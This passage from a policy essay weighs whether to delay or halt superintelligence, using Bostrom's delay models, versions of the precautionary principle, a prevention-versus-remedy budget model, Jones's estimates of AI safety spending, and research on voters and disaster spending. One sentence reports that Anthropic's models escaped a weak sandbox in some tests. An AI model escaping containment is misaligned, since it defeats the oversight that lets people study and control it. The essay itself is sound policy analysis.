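| 10% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.62 |

If the rival would keep the benefit, building now becomes the better choice once the rival's chance passes about 34 per cent. If everyone would share it, waiting is better until that chance reaches about 96 per cent. A company that wants the benefit for itself can therefore have good reason to hurry even when humanity as a whole has good reason to wait. If two rivals both hurry and each has an even chance of getting the benefit, the expected value for each is −0.05, compared with 0.43 if both had waited.

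*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, since someone who had been holding back might decide that the risk was now acceptable.

All this assumes that people can learn whether a technology is dangerous without building it. Bostrom expects the fastest learning to come just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He would move quickly to that stage and pause there, for a few months to a few years in most of his scenarios. He also models a series of safety tests that riskier systems are more likely to fail. If the starting risk is equally likely to be any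 of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, the average risk is 50 per cent, and passing one test lowers it to roughly 20 per cent. The best plan in this model is to follow a rule for responding to the test results rather than set a fixed release date.

This is a reasonable answer to Collingridge, but it gives up on prevention, because the danger already exists when the pause begins. Safety then depends on keeping the system contained while people study it, and Anthropic's models have escaped a weak sandbox in some tests.

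### The lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is how long they could expect to live if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, building superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

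A second model lets safety research lower the risk over time. It favours waiting for as long as a further year's fall in the risk saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is today's risk, r is the rate at which research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model favours launching at once. The table gives results calculated from this formula with Bostrom's death rates.

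| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk is 20% today | Best delay if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it need not be long if progress is very fast. After the longest delay in the table, the risk of killing everyone would still be about 19 per cent, and going ahead would be the best choice under the model.

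These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent a year, which matches a remaining life of 40 years if people of every age are equally likely to die. But 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people is about 0.76 per cent, which would lengthen the delay from eight months to about 11 years. This is somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as the people alive today aged, but even after a rough correction the delay would still be years rather than months. Bostrom also assumes that deaths fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, although new treatments would take time to reach everyone.

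In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that the calculation counts only people alive today, and that most people would never accept a large risk of universal death for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The point about consent is the strongest, because it exposes a flaw in the comparison with surgery. A patient chooses an operation for himself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. The old and the sick would gain most from an early launch, as Bostrom notes, and the young and healthy have more to lose.

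Bostrom acknowledges, in a note posted with the paper, that a full judgement would need to consider other factors, including the risk to humanity's long-term future. Counting future generations would favour a longer delay, since extinction would be a far greater loss while the harm from a year's delay would stay about the same. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that almost nobody would accept devastating sacrifices now for benefits over the next billion years, because nobody can predict so far ahead. That is a good objection to detailed plans for the distant future, but it is weaker against extinction, because it is very predictable that extinction would leave no later generations.

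Bostrom's work nevertheless weakens the third premise as campaigners usually state it. Governments can lift a mistaken halt, but they cannot bring back anyone who died because of it. If a one-year halt led to all 62 million of those deaths, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many people living today. Many campaigners would expect it to do so, but they need to argue for that figure rather than assume that delay does no harm.

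### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions like this one, but it has weaker and stronger versions. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that every version specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a response. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that if serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The International Court of Justice took much the same view of climate change. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and campaigners in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity. The World Charter for Nature of 1982 is the strictest of these, holding that activities should not proceed unless people fully understand their possible harm.

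The weak version of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute but offers little guidance, since it does not specify how much to spend or on what evidence. The strict versions would clearly forbid superintelligence for now. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they would forbid everything else too, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm.

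Bostrom lists ways in which a halt to AI development could also end badly. Work might move to secret military projects, or an accusation of cheating might start a conflict. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. The system for enforcing a halt could also push the world towards totalitarian rule. If the principle forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe, it forbids both building superintelligence and halting its development.

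The philosopher Daniel Steel offered a partial solution in 2014. He holds that people should apply the same standard of evidence to a precaution as to the danger, and should reject any version of the precautionary principle that would also forbid the precaution it recommends. A version that meets these conditions could support a halt if the evidence that superintelligence might kill everyone was clearly better than the evidence that a halt might. The evidence about superintelligence is probably clearly better at present, but making that comparison still requires people to judge probabilities.

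Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, proposed in 2006 that people should avoid the worst outcome if three conditions hold: they have no reliable probabilities, the alternatives include outcomes they could not accept, and they care little about any gains beyond what the safe option offers. The first two fit superintelligence well, since experts' estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to 70 per cent and one possible outcome is extinction. Bostrom and Häggström disagree about the third. A healthy person of 30 might give up the chance of a much longer life without much regret, but someone dying of cancer might not. The third condition is easier to meet for a temporary halt than for a permanent ban, although people who died during the halt would still miss the benefits.

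## How to divide effort between prevention and remedy

A government that decides to act early must still choose whether to spend all its money on preventing the danger or keep some in reserve in case prevention fails.

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes two ways to guard against a loss. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as a door lock does for burglary. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller if it happens, as keeping little cash in the house does.

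Ehrlich and Becker's distinction between self-protection and self-insurance differs slightly from the one between preventive and remedial measures. They would call a hotline between nuclear powers self-protection because it lowers the chance of war, but it is remedial because the weapons already exist. Their distinction still applies if we treat the arrival of the danger as the event to avoid. Preventive spending then counts as self-protection, and remedial spending counts as self-insurance because it lowers the expected loss once the danger exists.

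### A model with two budgets

Let x be spending on prevention and y spending on the remedy. Suppose that the danger arises with probability 0.2/(1 + x), and that the expected loss once it exists is 100/(1 + y), in the same units as the spending. The total cost is then

x + y + 20/[(1 + x)(1 + y)]

A government that spends nothing faces an expected loss of 20. The cheapest mix spends about 1.7 each on prevention and remedy, which cuts the chance of the danger from 20 per cent to about 7 and the loss if it happens from 100 to about 37. Spending and expected loss then total about 6.1, compared with at least 7.9 or so for prevention alone. The mix is cheaper because the first unit spent on prevention halves the chance and the first unit spent on remedy halves the loss, while the third unit spent on prevention cuts the chance by only a quarter.

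The table shows how the best plan changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Prevention | Remedy | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of spending work | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| The remedy has an even chance of working at all | 3.0 | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| No remedy works | 3.5 | 0 | 7.9 |
| The remedy works and can wait until the danger arises | 0.9 | 9, if needed | 2.9 |
| The danger already exists | 0 | 9 | 19 |

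If no remedy works, as may be true of superintelligence, the optimal spending on prevention doubles. Even a 50% chance that the remedy will fail is enough to justify spending most of the money on prevention.

The fourth row is by far the cheapest, because the government pays for the remedy only if it needs it. Many ordinary problems can be handled this way, which is one reason societies can often wait. But a remedy for an existential threat may have to be ready beforehand, because there may be no time to develop it afterwards.

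In the last row, which is roughly the position of the nuclear powers, the danger already exists, and prevention can only stop it from spreading or coming back. The total cost of 19 is about three times what the government would have expected to pay if it had started before the danger arose.

A loss of 100 is far too small to represent extinction. Raising it to 100,000 increases the best spending to about 26 each on prevention and remedy. The split stays even because it depends on how well each kind of spending works, not on the size of the loss. Higher stakes do make the lack of a remedy matter more. With a loss of 100,000 and no remedy, the best spending on prevention rises from about 26 to about 140.

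Money is also a poor measure of some losses. In 1977, Cook and Graham extended the theory to irreplaceable things, which have no perfect substitute on the market. Extinction is the extreme case, because it would leave nobody to compensate.

### How one kind of spending affects the other

Preventive and remedial measures draw on the same budget, and often on the same people. An engineer who could check whether a company's AI training run breaks a legal limit could instead look for flaws in power grid software. Ministers also have limited time, and a minister who has just announced an emergency plan may feel that the problem is under control.

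A remedy that works justifies spending less on prevention, and in the model it halves the amount worth spending. But if a government wrongly believes a remedy works and spends 1.7 each on prevention and the remedy, its total expected cost is 10.8, compared with 7.9 if it had known the remedy was useless. The experiments on geoengineering found little sign that ordinary people relax about prevention when they hear of a remedy, but planners have more opportunity to do so.

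Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, show how a whole government could make this mistake without anyone being careless. They imagine an island that floods every other year. The islanders can build dikes, which make floods rarer, or stockpile food for the flood years. With 15-foot dikes, the island floods only once in 11 years, so the islanders have ten dry years instead of one to save the same amount of food and can set aside less each year.

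Now suppose one ministry runs the stockpile and another builds the dikes. If the stockpile covers the whole loss, people live equally well in wet and dry years, and the dike ministry sees no benefit in preventing a flood because the saving appears in the other ministry's budget. In the extreme case, nobody builds any dikes. Ihori and McGuire conclude that countries tend to put too much into insurance and too little into making losses less likely.

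The extreme result holds only if a stockpile can make up for all the harm, and no stockpile could do that for a nuclear war, let alone extinction. The milder point about separate budgets is more useful. If a government pays one agency to keep AI developers within limits and another to repair the damage from AI attacks, it should let the first agency count the money it saves the second as a benefit of its work.

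The two kinds of measure can also support each other more directly. Inspectors who learn to track plutonium in a disarming country can use the same methods to catch a country starting to build weapons. Research on controlling today's AI models may show how dangerous the next ones will be, which would help a government decide whether to impose a halt and when to lift it. If a dangerous system appeared, officials could also use a register of advanced chips, drawn up to enforce a halt, to work out where to look.

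### Whether to strengthen every layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise governments to invest significantly in all three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience) because each has diminishing returns. The first money spent on a layer usually buys the cheap improvements. Further spending on that layer achieves less, until another layer becomes an equally good investment.

The layers may offer very different returns from the start. If a billion dollars spent on banning a technology reduces the risk more than ten billion spent on surviving it, splitting the money evenly is wasteful. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mostly accept this objection. They would skip a layer where spending is futile, and they say that spreading money across all the layers tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

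If each unit spent on the remedy in the model above did only half as much, the loss would be 100/(1 + 0.5y), and the government should spend the first unit of its budget on prevention and divide the rest evenly between the two. If each unit did less than about 22 per cent as much as in the original model, the remedy should get nothing. But with a loss of 100,000 that threshold falls below 1 per cent, so even a very inefficient remedy deserves some money, provided that it works at all.

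So the advice to strengthen every layer is sounder for existential threats than for ordinary ones, except when a remedy does nothing against the threat in question. Food stores would help after a nuclear winter but probably not against a hostile superintelligence. A government would be right to fund them because of the nuclear threat, but it should not count them as progress against the threat from AI.

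This advice concerns only extinction, but most people also want to avoid catastrophes that kill millions without threatening the species. Last refuges do little for the victims of such catastrophes, so a society that cares about them should put more into stopping catastrophes early. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave open how to divide money between different threats, such as AI and nuclear war, which is the choice a finance ministry would face.

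The layers can also fail together. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack had diverted flights there from another airport, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the case to show how one disaster can disable the protection against the next. They would therefore also fund efforts to reduce conditions that weaken every layer at once, such as wars that make governments unwilling to cooperate.

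### What reducing AI's risk is worth

The size of the total budget is a separate question, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to answer for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 or 20 years, this would be 5 to 10 per cent of GDP a year. This estimate does not account for whether the spending would reduce the risk.

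Jones then builds a model that includes the effectiveness of spending. His main assumptions are these:

- AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, once, at the end of ten years.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Only people alive today count.

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount would be 5.9 per cent. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was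 small and spending did little to reduce it.

These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and he values removing that half at about 0.6 of a year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost almost 1.6 years' GDP. The model appears to include only one year of that cost. If all ten years were counted and his other assumptions kept, the best level of spending would be zero at a 1 per cent risk and about 8 per cent of GDP a year at 5 per cent, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

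That is still an enormous sum, and justifying it doesn't require concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. They think such analysis is a better basis for policy in a democracy than an appeal to the distant future, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

The weakest part of the calculation is its estimate of how much the spending would reduce risk. Nobody knows whether a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk or a tenth of it, or whether there are enough researchers to spend it on. Jones also assumes that companies will go on to develop advanced AI, so his model leaves out a halt, whose main drawback would be lost growth and medical progress. The model also gives one total for all safety work without dividing it between prevention and remedy.

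### What voters reward

Governments spend far less than such calculations recommend, even on dangers that everyone agrees are real. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether American voters partly explain this. They combined records of federal disaster spending, storm and flood damage, and presidential votes in about 3,100 counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which is spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, which is spending beforehand, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings in each election.

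When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, with one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all. The four-year figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from less than $2 to about $13. Both figures are averages over past projects, and governments probably chose the best projects first, so an additional dollar would prevent less damage. Even so, the estimates suggest the country was spending too little on preparedness.

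The study compares action before a disaster with relief after it, not preventive measures with remedial ones. Storms and floods already exist as dangers, so a levee is a mitigating measure. Voters didn't reward action before the harm, which is when any measure against an existential threat has to be taken. Safety from extinction is also a benefit everyone shares, and voters rewarded relief only when it went to individuals, not when it paid for shared work such as clearing debris.

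Later research found more support for prevention among voters. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. They found that 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention (including preparedness) ahead of relief, while 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, after concern about Covid had faded, again found a strong preference for prevention.

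People may say such things in a survey but vote differently. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked up state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on the ballot since 1990. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of legislatures' referendums on all subjects, but only 11 were about disaster preparedness.

The two sets of findings can both be right. A survey or ballot paper states exactly what the government did or wants to do. In an ordinary election, few voters know how much their county received for flood control, but they notice a relief cheque. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study consistent with this, in which opposition came from a lack of information about the benefits of preparedness, not a lack of experience with disasters. Politicians may be misinformed too. Gilens and colleagues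 cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

A disaster can draw attention to preparedness for a while. In January 2005 experts called California's flood defences a "ticking time bomb", and that August Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. The next year 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 named repairing the flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain such a large drop. Campaigners against existential threats cannot count on even this brief attention, because the first disaster might leave no chance to prepare for another.

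### Prevention that nobody sees

Lack of publicity is only part of the problem. Even a well-informed voter has to imagine the flood that a levee prevented. The benefit may also come years after the politician who funded the levee has left office.

When prevention succeeds, the threat can look like a false alarm. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that might have misread the new date. Little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. People could at least compare countries that had prepared thoroughly with others that had done less. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would not allow such a comparison, because it would apply to every country.

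Waiting longer does little to show whether a preventive measure works. Suppose a measure is equally likely to halve a yearly risk of 1 per cent or to do nothing. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the probability that it works rises only from 50 to 56 per cent. A government that judged the measure by results could face proposals to cut its budget long before it had much evidence either way.

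Evidence about what causes a disaster is more useful than the number of years without one. Modellers could estimate the effect of the Montreal Protocol because chemists understood how CFCs destroy ozone. Nobody has a comparable understanding of superintelligence, so a successful halt to its development would probably look pointless to many people, and more so each year it lasted.

Remedial measures are easier to defend in public than preventive ones because people can see their results. A government can film workers cutting up a missile, and a software company can publish a list of the flaws it has repaired. But these results may not matter much. Removing 1,000 old warheads from storage, for example, would look impressive but might hardly change the risk of war.

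Governments can make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, gained about 1.9 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in participating counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

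### Who bears the cost

A ban on superintelligence would mainly affect the few companies that want to build it, their investors, and governments that hope to lead its development. They would lose a future opportunity, since superintelligence does not exist yet. Nuclear disarmament would take away weapons that the armies of nine governments already rely on. Most other countries would give up nothing, which helps explain why so many of them adopted the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

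People usually resist losing what they have more than they resist forgoing a gain, and a nuclear power is much harder to coerce than a company. Both are reasons to act before anyone has the dangerous technology. The advantage of acting early shrinks as companies and pension funds invest in expectation of superintelligence, because a ban would then destroy wealth that people already count as theirs.

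Those who benefit from prevention can sometimes pay those who give something up for it. American power companies in effect did this when they bought diluted uranium from Russian warheads. It is less clear who would compensate a company for not building a superintelligence, or how they would agree on the amount.

Jones asks whether governments should instead charge the people who create the risk, by taxing the chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research. Such a tax would slow development a little while funding remedies, and it would make companies pay for some of the risk they impose on everyone else. Governments would lose this income if they ever halted development.
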